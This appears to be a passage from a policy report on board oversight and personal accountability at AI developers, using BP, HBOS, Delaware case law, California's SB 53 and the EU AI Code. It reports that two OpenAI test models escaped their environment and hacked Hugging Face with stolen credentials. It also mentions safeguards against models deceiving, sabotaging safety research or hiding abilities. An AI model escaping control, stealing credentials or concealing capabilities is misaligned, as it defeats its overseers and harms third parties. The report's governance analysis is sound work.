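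The committee could not have prevented the disaster on the day, when the crew and engineers made the critical decisions within hours. But the board had earlier approved BP's annual plans, which shaped managers' individual targets, and the non-executives could have opposed a plan that set cost targets for drilling without matching process safety goals. They would have needed to know how drilling managers earned their bonuses and why that was dangerous. The Chemical Safety Board thought that directors without industry knowledge were poorly placed to challenge these incentives, though it only raised the possibility that an expert director would have made a difference.

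An AI developer's safety committee has one advantage over BP's, because the release of a model is a single, identifiable decision that a committee can have the power to stop, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does. But much of the risk may come from everyday choices about training, security and the internal use of models. Directors can influence those choices mainly through budgets, targets and pay, as BP's directors could have influenced drilling.

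### The shareholder suit

In May 2010 shareholders began filing derivative claims in US courts on BP's behalf. They argued that its managers and directors had knowingly put cost-cutting ahead of safety, according to Insurance Journal (2011). But they based their claims on the UK Companies Act 2006, according to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability.

The defendants asked a federal court in Texas to dismiss the case. According to Courthouse News Service, they argued that the shareholders did not have the English High Court's permission to continue, that the US was the wrong place for the case, and that the court had no jurisdiction over the individual defendants. On 15 September 2011 Judge Keith Ellison dismissed the case because England was a "far more appropriate forum" for a dispute about the internal governance of a British company. He added that he might reverse the dismissal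 if the English courts refused to take the case, according to The Independent's *BP lawsuit dismissed in US*.

Ellison therefore did not decide whether the directors had breached their duties. In England the shareholders would have faced the same obstacles that later defeated ClientEarth's claim against Shell's directors. After the dismissal, Ellison still had before him other shareholders' claims for their own losses rather than for harm to the company, including a securities fraud claim by New York and Ohio pension funds.

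### Did the committee measure the right things?

BP's published figures support both a favourable and an unfavourable view of the committee's work. In the table, a loss of containment is any escape of material from the pipe or tank meant to hold it.

| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injuries per 200,000 hours | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Oil spills | 417 | 340 | 335 | 234 | 261 |
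| Losses of containment | not given | not given | 658 | 537 | 418 |
| Deaths of employees and contractors | 7 | 7 | 5 | 18 | 14 |

On the favourable view, the committee improved the safety measures it tracked. Between 2006 and 2009 the injury rate fell by 29% and oil spills by 44%. Losses of containment, a much better indicator of process safety than injuries, fell by 18% in 2009 and by a further 22% in 2010. Browne's successor, Tony Hayward, also told shareholders that reported major incidents in refining and marketing had fallen by 90% since 2005. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that BP did not give the number of incidents behind that percentage, so shareholders could not judge it.

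Inspectors' findings at Texas City, the refinery that had received the most attention, also count against the favourable view. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator found 439 wilful violations there, and in August 2010 BP agreed to pay a record $50.6 million for failing to correct hazards. Although the committee had an independent expert and better indicators than in 2005, the refinery was still breaking safety rules on a large scale.

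The less favourable view is that the committee measured the wrong things. Process Engineering's *BP 'slipped and tripped' to Macondo disaster* (2012) reports that the Chemical Safety Board found that year that BP, Transocean, trade associations and US regulators had all judged offshore safety largely by injuries and deaths. The injury rate was a poor guide even to deaths, since 18 contractors died in 2009, when the rate was the lowest in the table. Transocean told shareholders that 2010, the year its rig exploded, had been its best year ever for safety by its own injury measures, and disclosed bonuses that reflected this.

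The second view fits the drilling business better, since neither injuries nor oil spills could show whether a well was close to a blowout. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggests more useful indicators, such as how often gas or fluid unexpectedly enters a well, how quickly crews respond, and how many inspections are overdue. At Texas City, however, better indicators would not have been enough, because somebody also had to check that managers fixed reported problems.

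Managers have reason to prefer indicators that are easy to collect and likely to improve. At an AI developer, these might include the share of planned safety tests completed or how often a model refuses harmful requests. The closest equivalent to fluid entering a well would be a near miss in which a model got around safeguards during internal use. Both indicators could improve every quarter while nobody told the board how often this happened.

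A safety committee can protect itself by choosing some of the indicators and asking for each model's results separately, so that an average does not hide a bad one. Outside checks also help, but only if the results go straight to the directors. At Pike River, a New Zealand coal mine that exploded in 2010, the board never learned that an insurance survey had identified the risk of a methane explosion. When an indicator disappears from the board papers, as overdue inspections did at BP, the committee should ask who removed it and why.

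## HBOS and the personal accountability rules for UK bank directors

HBOS, one of the UK's largest banks, came close to running out of money in October 2008. It was formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax, a mortgage lender, and Bank of Scotland. After HBOS and other banks failed, Parliament passed rules that make named individuals, including some non-executives, answer to a regulator for particular parts of a bank's work. Company law, by contrast, gives every director the same general duties.

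### How HBOS failed

The HBOS board approved plans for rapid growth, much of it in loans on commercial property. Lending grew by about 10% a year and customers' deposits by only 5%, so the bank's borrowing from financial markets rose from £187 billion at the end of 2004 to £282 billion three years later. When this funding became scarce, HBOS needed emergency loans from the Bank of England, and Lloyds TSB took it over. HBOS recorded losses of £52.6 billion on its loans and securities between 2008 and 2011. These figures come from *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), an inquiry by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the two regulators that now supervise UK banks.

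The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of MPs and peers, had already investigated. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013) reports the commission's estimate that the losses would have made HBOS insolvent even without its funding problems. The commission called the bank's corporate governance "a model of self-delusion". According to City AM's *Former HBOS non-executive directors including then-chairman Lord Stevenson and Sir Charles Dunstone*, former non-executives rejected some of the conclusions of the regulators' 2015 inquiry, saying that it played down the effect of a financial crisis that nobody could have foreseen. However, the crisis hit every bank, and the commission found that HBOS's losses were substantially worse than those of comparable banks.

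### What the non-executives knew and asked

Twelve non-executives, including the chairman, Lord Stevenson, served on the HBOS board in the years before the bank failed. Only one, John Mack, had a background in banking, and he joined in May 2007. Sir Ron Garrick, a successful industrialist, chaired the committee that oversaw risk in the Corporate Division, which lent to businesses and later lost £21.9 billion. He told investigators that he knew banking only as a customer, through companies' loans and overdrafts. Sir Charles Dunstone, who chaired the equivalent committee for retail banking, agreed that someone else on the board would have to judge whether risk controls were adequate.

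Stevenson said that he had looked for bankers but that top executives at other large banks could not or would not join a competitor's board. The FCA and PRA replied that he might have succeeded sooner by considering bankers below the top level. AI developers have a similar difficulty, because many of the people who best understand advanced models work for a rival or own shares in one. Developers could also look beyond chief executives, for instance to academics or researchers who have left the industry.

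Accounts differ on how hard the non-executives pressed the executives. Most directors the regulators interviewed said that Stevenson welcomed debate, and Garrick called it the best board he had ever sat on. But Jo Dawson, an executive, said that Stevenson sometimes gave his own view of a proposal before inviting questions, and in a 2007 review the non-executives asked for more debate. The minutes provide little evidence either way, since they often just summarised the papers.

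The regulators therefore relied on how the board responded to bad news, and admitted that this evidence was circumstantial. Between 2006 and 2008 Peter Cummings, the head of the Corporate Division, repeatedly told the board that his loans were low-risk and of good quality. During that time the board received a growing list of very large loans to companies with weak credit ratings. The regulators found no sign that anyone asked Cummings to reconcile his assurances with this list, or that the board questioned the bank's practice of raising risk limits whenever it was about to breach them.

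The monthly board papers made it harder for directors to ask good questions. The investor relations team, whose job was to present the bank to shareholders, coordinated them. The papers gave good news more space than bad, and so much text was marked in red as important that readers could not tell what mattered. Some warnings were still clear, such as the statement in April 2008 that 22% of the Corporate Division's credit ratings were out of date and 60% needed attention.

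HBOS had no board committee for risk and, until November 2007, no statement of how much risk the whole group would accept. It created the post of group risk director in 2005 and filled it three times by 2008. The first two holders had no previous experience in risk, and none of the three stayed longer than 18 months.

One internal warning reached the board. City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports that Paul Moore, a former head of risk at HBOS, told the parliamentary commission that senior executives had ignored his concerns and that people who checked on the business faced threatening behaviour. He also objected that risk staff reported to executives responsible for growth. The FCA and PRA confirm that whistleblowing allegations, and the investigation that followed, brought the appointment of a non-specialist as risk director directly to the board's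 attention in 2005.

Moore's account is disputed. Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job* notes that he may have had a personal grievance about losing his post, and that the accountants KPMG may have found that his rigour was not the reason he lost it. But the article adds that the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, had known of weaknesses in HBOS's risk management since late 2002. In December 2004 the FSA still found that the risk team lacked influence over the business. The board could have asked why the team lacked influence without accepting Moore's account.

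HBOS had no controlling owner who could dismiss awkward directors, and no one the regulators interviewed described either of its chief executives as domineering. The non-executives were therefore fairly well protected, and they had the authority to demand better board papers, but most did not know enough to see which questions mattered.

### One fine, for an executive

In 2012 the FSA fined Cummings £500,000 and banned him from the City for life, The Courier reports. He was the only director it penalised, and none of the twelve non-executives received a fine or a ban. The FSA also took action against Bank of Scotland, the HBOS subsidiary that had made the loans. The parliamentary commission, however, placed the main blame on Stevenson and the two former chief executives, Sir James Crosby and Andy Hornby.

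Andrew Green, a barrister, reviewed the FSA's decisions and explained them to MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Independent review of the report into the failure of HBOS* (2015). The FSA had so much information about Cummings that it did not properly consider anyone else at the start. Its enforcement staff also feared losing cases against senior bankers. In 2010 they considered investigating Hornby and accepted that the legal test was met, but one of them warned that his conduct would be difficult to separate from that of the finance director and the head of risk. By mid-2011 it was too late to investigate anyone else for misconduct.

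The new regulators opened further investigations in 2016. Because of the time limits, they could seek only bans, not fines. According to the FCA, they gathered more than two million documents and closed the cases in 2022 without taking action. The Bank of England's *Cost of the investigations into HBOS Senior Managers* (2022) gives the cost as about £7.2 million, more than 14 times the fine on Cummings.

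### How the new rules treat executives and non-executives

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms. Under the previous system, every non-executive at a bank needed the regulator's approval, and the HBOS directors had it. The new rules require approval for fewer non-executives but give those who need it specific responsibilities.

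All of a bank's executive directors count as senior managers. So do the chair, the senior independent director and the non-executives who chair the audit, risk, remuneration and nomination committees. The regulators must approve each of them before they start, and can refuse anyone who is not "fit and proper", a test that covers competence as well as honesty.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what he or she personally answers for. The bank must also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, so that someone is responsible for everything important. The regulators prescribe some responsibilities, and several of these suit non-executives. For example, the chair answers for the training of board members, and a non-executive normally answers for the independence of the whistleblowing system. Nobody at HBOS had a personal regulatory duty to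 protect either of these.

The third step is the duty of responsibility. To penalise a senior manager under it, a regulator must prove that the bank broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity at the time, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. Which steps are reasonable depends on the manager's job. The executive in charge of lending might have to show that staff checked borrowers properly. The chair of the risk committee would have to show that the committee met often enough, received usable reports and followed up on bad ones.

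Non-executives without one of these posts are "notified" directors. The bank checks their fitness itself and tells the regulators about the appointment.

| | Executive directors | Chair, senior independent director, committee chairs | Other non-executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's approval | Required | Required | Not required |
| Statement of responsibilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty of responsibility | For the areas they run | For their oversight roles | No |
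| Basic conduct rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to disclose to regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The basic conduct rules require integrity, due skill and care, and openness with regulators. A director must also tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to be told, even if nobody has asked. Company law imposes no such general duty. A non-executive of a bank who loses a vote on a serious risk may therefore have to report it, and the other directors know this when they vote.

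The regulators enforce these rules themselves, and need neither a shareholder willing to sue nor proof that the company lost money.

### Few cases against non-executives

The new rules have produced few penalties for poor oversight, and the best-known one was against an executive. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a disastrous move to a new computer system. He had not made sure TSB had enough evidence that its main supplier was ready. An AI executive who approved a release just because a contractor said testing was complete would be open to the same criticism.

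Two prominent cases against non-executives, both under the older rules, concerned personal conduct rather than whether they had questioned the executives hard enough. The FCA banned Paul Flowers, the former chair of the Co-operative Bank, for conduct that included misusing his work phone and email account. Angela Burns, a non-executive at two mutual societies, received a ban and a £20,000 fine for failing to disclose conflicts of interest.

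Green thought that statements of responsibilities would have made it easier to decide whom to investigate at HBOS. But he told MPs that proving personal fault by senior bankers would "always be a very big ask". Proving fault by non-executives is probably harder still, because they make fewer decisions and depend on what others tell them.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government and the two regulators want to halve the burden of the regime on firms. They consulted on changes in July 2025, and most of the first set, which needed no new law, took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). *Reform of the UK Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (Hayes, Shamsee and colleagues, 2026) calls these changes incremental.

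The second set goes further. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government said it would let regulators accept notice of some senior appointments instead of approving them first. It would also remove the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities from statute and let regulators decide what to require. Most of the 58 responses to its consultation favoured more flexibility over approvals. A minority of respondents feared that banks would appoint unsuitable people under pressure from, for example, a group's headquarters. A foreign parent could put the same pressure on a UK AI developer.

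On 22 October 2026 the regulators published detailed proposals. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that notification would replace approval for some senior roles, but the duty of responsibility would still apply to the people in them. The FCA expects firms' yearly compliance costs to fall by about 53%, but acknowledges that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that lawyers have warned the change could let in "bad apples".

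The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the FCA hopes to put the changes into effect in the second half of that year. The changes depend on the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), which reached the House of Commons on 15 September 2026 and in late November still had the text the Lords had sent.

### What an equivalent for AI developers would need

Under rules like those for banks, and if several other conditions were met, a regulator could act against a chief executive who released a model without the safety case that the developer's framework requires, even if the model harmed nobody.

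The duty of responsibility applies only when a firm has broken a regulatory requirement, so a developer's framework would first have to be binding, as some US and EU laws now make it. A UK law could require developers to follow their published frameworks and to notify the regulator before weakening them. Without the notification requirement, a developer could raise its thresholds as HBOS raised its limits.

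The regulator would also need power over individuals. Bank regulators have it because a bank cannot operate without their permission, so they can set conditions on who runs it. An AI law would have to create a similar power, perhaps by barring developers of the most capable models from employing anyone the regulator had rejected for a listed role. The regulator would need staff able to judge a safety case, and the confidence to do so. The FSA avoided criticising banks' business models partly because it feared being seen as a "shadow director", someone who runs a company from outside its board.

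Each commitment would then need a named person responsible for it. For the rule on safety cases, the chief executive could answer for the decision to release, and the head of safety research for the accuracy of the test results. A non-executive chairing a safety committee could answer for whether the committee received those results in time and directly from the testers, and whether it pursued any gaps. If the chief executive bypassed the committee, the regulator would know whom to investigate first. The non-executive would have a defence if the committee had asked for the results and reported that they were missing.

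Investigators need access to records because they often arrive years later. HBOS's minutes were so brief that investigators had to guess what directors had asked. A developer should have to keep each version of a safety case, the underlying test results, and a log of who proposed each change to a threshold and why. The time limit for penalties should also be long, since harm from a model may emerge slowly.

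Finally, there must be a penalty that executives would care about. A fine of £500,000 could be trivial to someone whose shares in an AI developer are worth hundreds of millions. A ban from senior posts would be harder to ignore, but a ban in one country would not stop someone from taking the same job abroad.

Such a system would give non-executives a regulator to inform and a legal reason to do so. It would also help them inside the company, because they could ask a named executive for evidence that he or she had taken reasonable steps. It would not give them more votes, and an owner could still remove them.

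### Does personal accountability make directors defensive?

Critics of personal accountability argue that directors who fear a penalty will spend their time building a paper trail. There is good evidence that the regime creates paperwork, but most of that evidence concerns the part covering staff below the senior managers. Firms told the Treasury that they had to reassess thousands of people every year, and several said the resulting certificate had become a formality. A version for AI developers could leave out that part and cover only the few dozen people who decide on training, security and release.

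The evidence on senior people is more favourable but weaker. In the PRA's own evaluation in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. The small number of penalties gives non-executives little reason to be defensive and not much more reason to be diligent.

Another objection is that a named responsibility draws non-executives into management, so they end up checking their own work. The bank rules try to prevent this by limiting non-executives' responsibilities to oversight. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the PRA applies a similar distinction to investors. An investor's representative can sit on a bank's board as a notified non-executive, and needs approval as a senior manager only if they have a continued and sustained role in its day-to-day running.

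HBOS offers some evidence that closeness to the business is not the main danger. Its non-executives chaired committees that oversaw risk in individual divisions, and the inquiries did not criticise them for taking over the executives' jobs. Tony Hobson, who had spent 15 years at an insurer, said this experience helped him understand the insurance division he oversaw. Garrick had no such background in corporate lending. At an AI developer, a non-executive could interpret test results and ask for a missing test while still overseeing the head of safety's work, but approving every test would mean doing that work.

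## US oversight duties and the laws that make safety frameworks binding

A regime like the one for UK banks would need a law that makes safety frameworks binding. Some US states and the EU now have such laws, and in the US they can also change what directors owe their own company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and under Delaware's oversight duty, directors who ignore whether their company obeys the law may have to compensate it for the resulting losses.

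### Delaware's oversight duty

The duty is also called the Caremark duty, after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million in the mid-1990s over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1996 the judge, William Allen, approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but wrote that a board must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system brings legal problems to its attention. He also thought such claims extremely hard to win, and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes his description of them as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

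In *Stone v Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court set out two ways directors can breach their duty of oversight. They can fail to set up any reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously ignore it, including any "red flags" it produces. In both cases the claimant must show bad faith, meaning that the directors were "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" (quoted in Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera*, 2019). The bank in *Stone v Ritter* had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The claim against its directors failed because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though the system had not worked.

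Shareholders who want damages from an inattentive board have to prove bad faith. Carelessness is not enough, largely because most big Delaware companies have adopted a charter exemption that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions. The exemption cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith, and the court in *Stone v Ritter* classed bad-faith failures of oversight as disloyalty.

The board normally decides whether the company sues anyone. Shareholders who want to sue on its behalf must also give specific facts showing that a majority of the directors could not judge the claim fairly, usually because those directors would probably be liable. They must do this before seeing most of the evidence.

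In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder lawsuit against directors of Blue Bell Creameries to proceed after a 2015 listeria outbreak in the company's products killed three people. The court held that the alleged facts supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly told the board about operations. The court did not accept this as a substitute for board monitoring, because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

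Two years later, a judge also let Boeing shareholders' oversight claim against the company's directors go ahead, on both routes, while describing the shareholders' task as "extremely difficult" (*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn 2021). Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed their noses down. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but according to the complaint it never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the aircraft's development and its grounding in 2019. A former director had said that the board had no tools to oversee safety.

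Zurn dismissed the claim against Boeing's executives because the shareholders had not shown that the board was incapable of pursuing it. That left the directors to decide whether to sue the executives. The directors settled the claim against themselves before trial for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*, and their insurers paid.

Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the *Boeing* decision in a series of cases that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety. An AI developer's board that never discussed its safety framework would be in a similar position to Boeing's, but shareholders would probably sue only after a disaster.

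### Why breaking the law is different from taking a risk

Delaware judges give directors wide freedom to take commercial risks, even ones that turn out terribly. In 2009 a judge dismissed most of a shareholder lawsuit against Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. The shareholders pointed to warnings about the housing market, but the judge held that the oversight duty does not make directors liable for misjudging business risk. Otherwise, courts would be deciding with hindsight which risks a company should have taken.

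Directors may not choose to have the company break the law, even when doing so is profitable. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, whose coal mine had exploded and killed 29 people, Judge Leo Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." A director who knowingly lets the company break safety law for profit is disloyal to the company.

Directors who knowingly depart from a voluntary safety framework can argue that they took a business risk, as Citigroup's directors did. But if a statute requires the company to follow the framework, they may be knowingly breaking the law.

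### Comparison with UK law

The UK's duty of care is stricter on paper. English courts can hold a director liable for carelessness alone, and section 232 of the Companies Act 2006 voids any provision that exempts a director from liability for negligence towards the company. A director who carelessly missed a warning in a test report could be liable to a UK company, but probably not to a Delaware one.

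In practice, lawsuits may pose a greater risk to directors of solvent companies in Delaware than in England. Boeing, for example, was still in business when its shareholders sued. Delaware shareholders can often inspect some board records before suing, and lawyers take these cases for a share of any recovery. In England, most of the large claims have come from liquidators.

### Who can sue over a public benefit corporation's purpose

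OpenAI's main company, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% was worth about $17 billion. A listing therefore opens these lawsuits to many more investors, though they may have bought their shares mainly for the returns.

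The duty is also easy to satisfy. Delaware's statute protects a director whose decision was informed and free of personal interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. Failing this test does not normally count as bad faith, so the charter's exemption can still apply.

OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee it, and they attached safety conditions to the company's 2025 restructuring.

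### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first US law to make safety frameworks binding. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Such a developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

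The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the review of test results before release or extensive internal use, and "internal governance practices to ensure implementation". But the law does not set the thresholds or require the board to approve the framework or any release. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than the one Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

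A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework. A similar ban applies to all frontier developers' statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly misreads its own framework may therefore have a defence to the charge of misleading the public, but the exception does not apply to the separate duty to comply with the framework.

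Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, not rivals, customers or non-executive directors.

The whistleblowing provisions are more useful to non-executives. A large developer must give staff who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. It must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in a report. Non-executives at BP and HBOS depended on papers prepared by managers, but directors of a large AI developer now have a legal right to some information that comes from safety staff. However, a company can still finish testing a model and release it between two quarterly reports.

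One gap in SB 53 is that a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, using what KQED describes as stolen credentials, among other methods. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the episode fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, but that OpenAI disclosed it anyway. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

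California has since added two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognised system of AI audits and independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Outside verification would complement SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as leaving companies to design their own risk management while letting government bodies check their claims.

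### New York, the EU and the UK

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, SB 53, but developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois has passed a similar law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed building a federal framework on the laws of all three states. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could also remove the duty to follow a framework.

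The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, whose safety and security chapter requires a safety framework. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must satisfy the Act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

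The Code is the only one of these regimes to give the board a specific job. A signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. A board committee, such as a risk committee, would satisfy this. Under the Code, the company should also make a senior executive responsible for monitoring the risks, and that person should not also run research or product development, a kind of separation that Barings and HBOS both lacked. Internal or outside reviewers should report to the overseeing body on whether the risk management system works.

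However, a company can choose which board is responsible for oversight. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. A parent company usually decides who sits on its subsidiary's board, and another part of the group may make the decisions about training a model.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
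|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Role for directors | Receive staff safety reports quarterly | None specified | Board or another independent body oversees risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
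| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The UK has no binding equivalent as of December 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' agreement, and the frameworks that companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit remain voluntary under UK law. A UK developer may still have to comply with the American or EU rules if it trains or sells models those rules cover.

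### Must directors now monitor the framework?

SB 53 and Delaware's oversight duty support the argument that outside directors have to monitor the safety framework or risk personal liability. A developer that departs from its framework now breaks California law. Preventing catastrophic harm is arguably as central to a developer of advanced models as food safety was to Blue Bell, so the board must make a good-faith effort to learn of breaches. Once the directors know of a breach, they cannot let it continue to protect the model's profits. The quarterly staff reports strengthen the argument, since a director who has received a written warning cannot easily claim ignorance.

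The argument could help a non-executive well before any lawsuit. The other directors may in good faith outvote a colleague who says that a release is too dangerous, but each of them takes on some personal risk by voting for it after that colleague has said that it would break the law and asked for the general counsel's advice in writing.

The size of the fines weakens the argument. A $1 million fine was about a millionth of OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, and few shareholders would bring a difficult case on the company's behalf over that amount. The breach would matter much more after an accident that cost the company billions, when it could serve as evidence that the directors had ignored the law. EU fines are a more immediate threat. A developer with worldwide revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a board that ignored that risk would find it hard to argue that the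 subject was minor.

Having to prove bad faith is a larger obstacle. A board with a safety committee, regular reports and minutes of its discussions has made an effort, even if the committee asks poor questions. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers and experts. If BP had been a Delaware company, its safety committee would probably have defeated a claim that the board had no oversight system. The duty therefore pushes boards to create committees and put safety on the agenda, but does much less to make them ask the right questions.

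Vague frameworks make bad faith even harder to prove, because a director cannot knowingly allow a breach if nobody can tell whether there has been one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework under SB 53.

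Finally, the company can change the framework. Under SB 53, a developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. Read literally, this would let a company weaken a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change to the public three weeks later. Directors who approved the change would not be consenting to a breach if the company told the truth about it. But the attorney general, journalists and shareholders will read the company's reasons, and non-executives can insist on seeing them before the change takes effect.

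### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 concerned vague wording. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that it was well ahead of its rivals on coding benchmarks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework since 2023.

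Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have added these safeguards before the release.

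OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this in testing. Its internal Safety Advisory Group had agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

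The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The critics also said that if OpenAI found its rules unclear, it should have clarified them before the release.

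That last criticism is the strongest, and a non-executive could have acted on it. A director who knew that the model had reached a new risk category could have asked which safeguards the framework required and whether they were in place. If the answer depended on a disputed reading of the framework, the board could have delayed the release until the company had amended the text and published its reasons.

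The allegation would still be a poor basis for an oversight claim. Directors who accepted management's reading, with the support of an internal safety group, would have a good defence against a charge of bad faith even if a court later preferred the critics' reading. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, still described the breach only as a claim made by some people. But the dispute has put OpenAI's directors on notice, which would make it harder for them to explain overlooking a similar ambiguity in future.

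### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The document is also the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. The law requires OpenAI to follow the commitments in the new framework. OpenAI also still uses the Preparedness Framework, a partly overlapping set of commitments that it has chosen to follow.

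Not For Private Gain calls the new document "watered-down" and lists several commitments that it leaves out or weakens:

- Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stops further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability in certain fields. The new framework has no equivalent rule.
- The older document commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations and on testing safeguards, whereas under the new one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input.
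- The Safety Advisory Group loses its stated responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient.
- The new framework applies mainly to models released outside the company, and to internal ones only in some cases.

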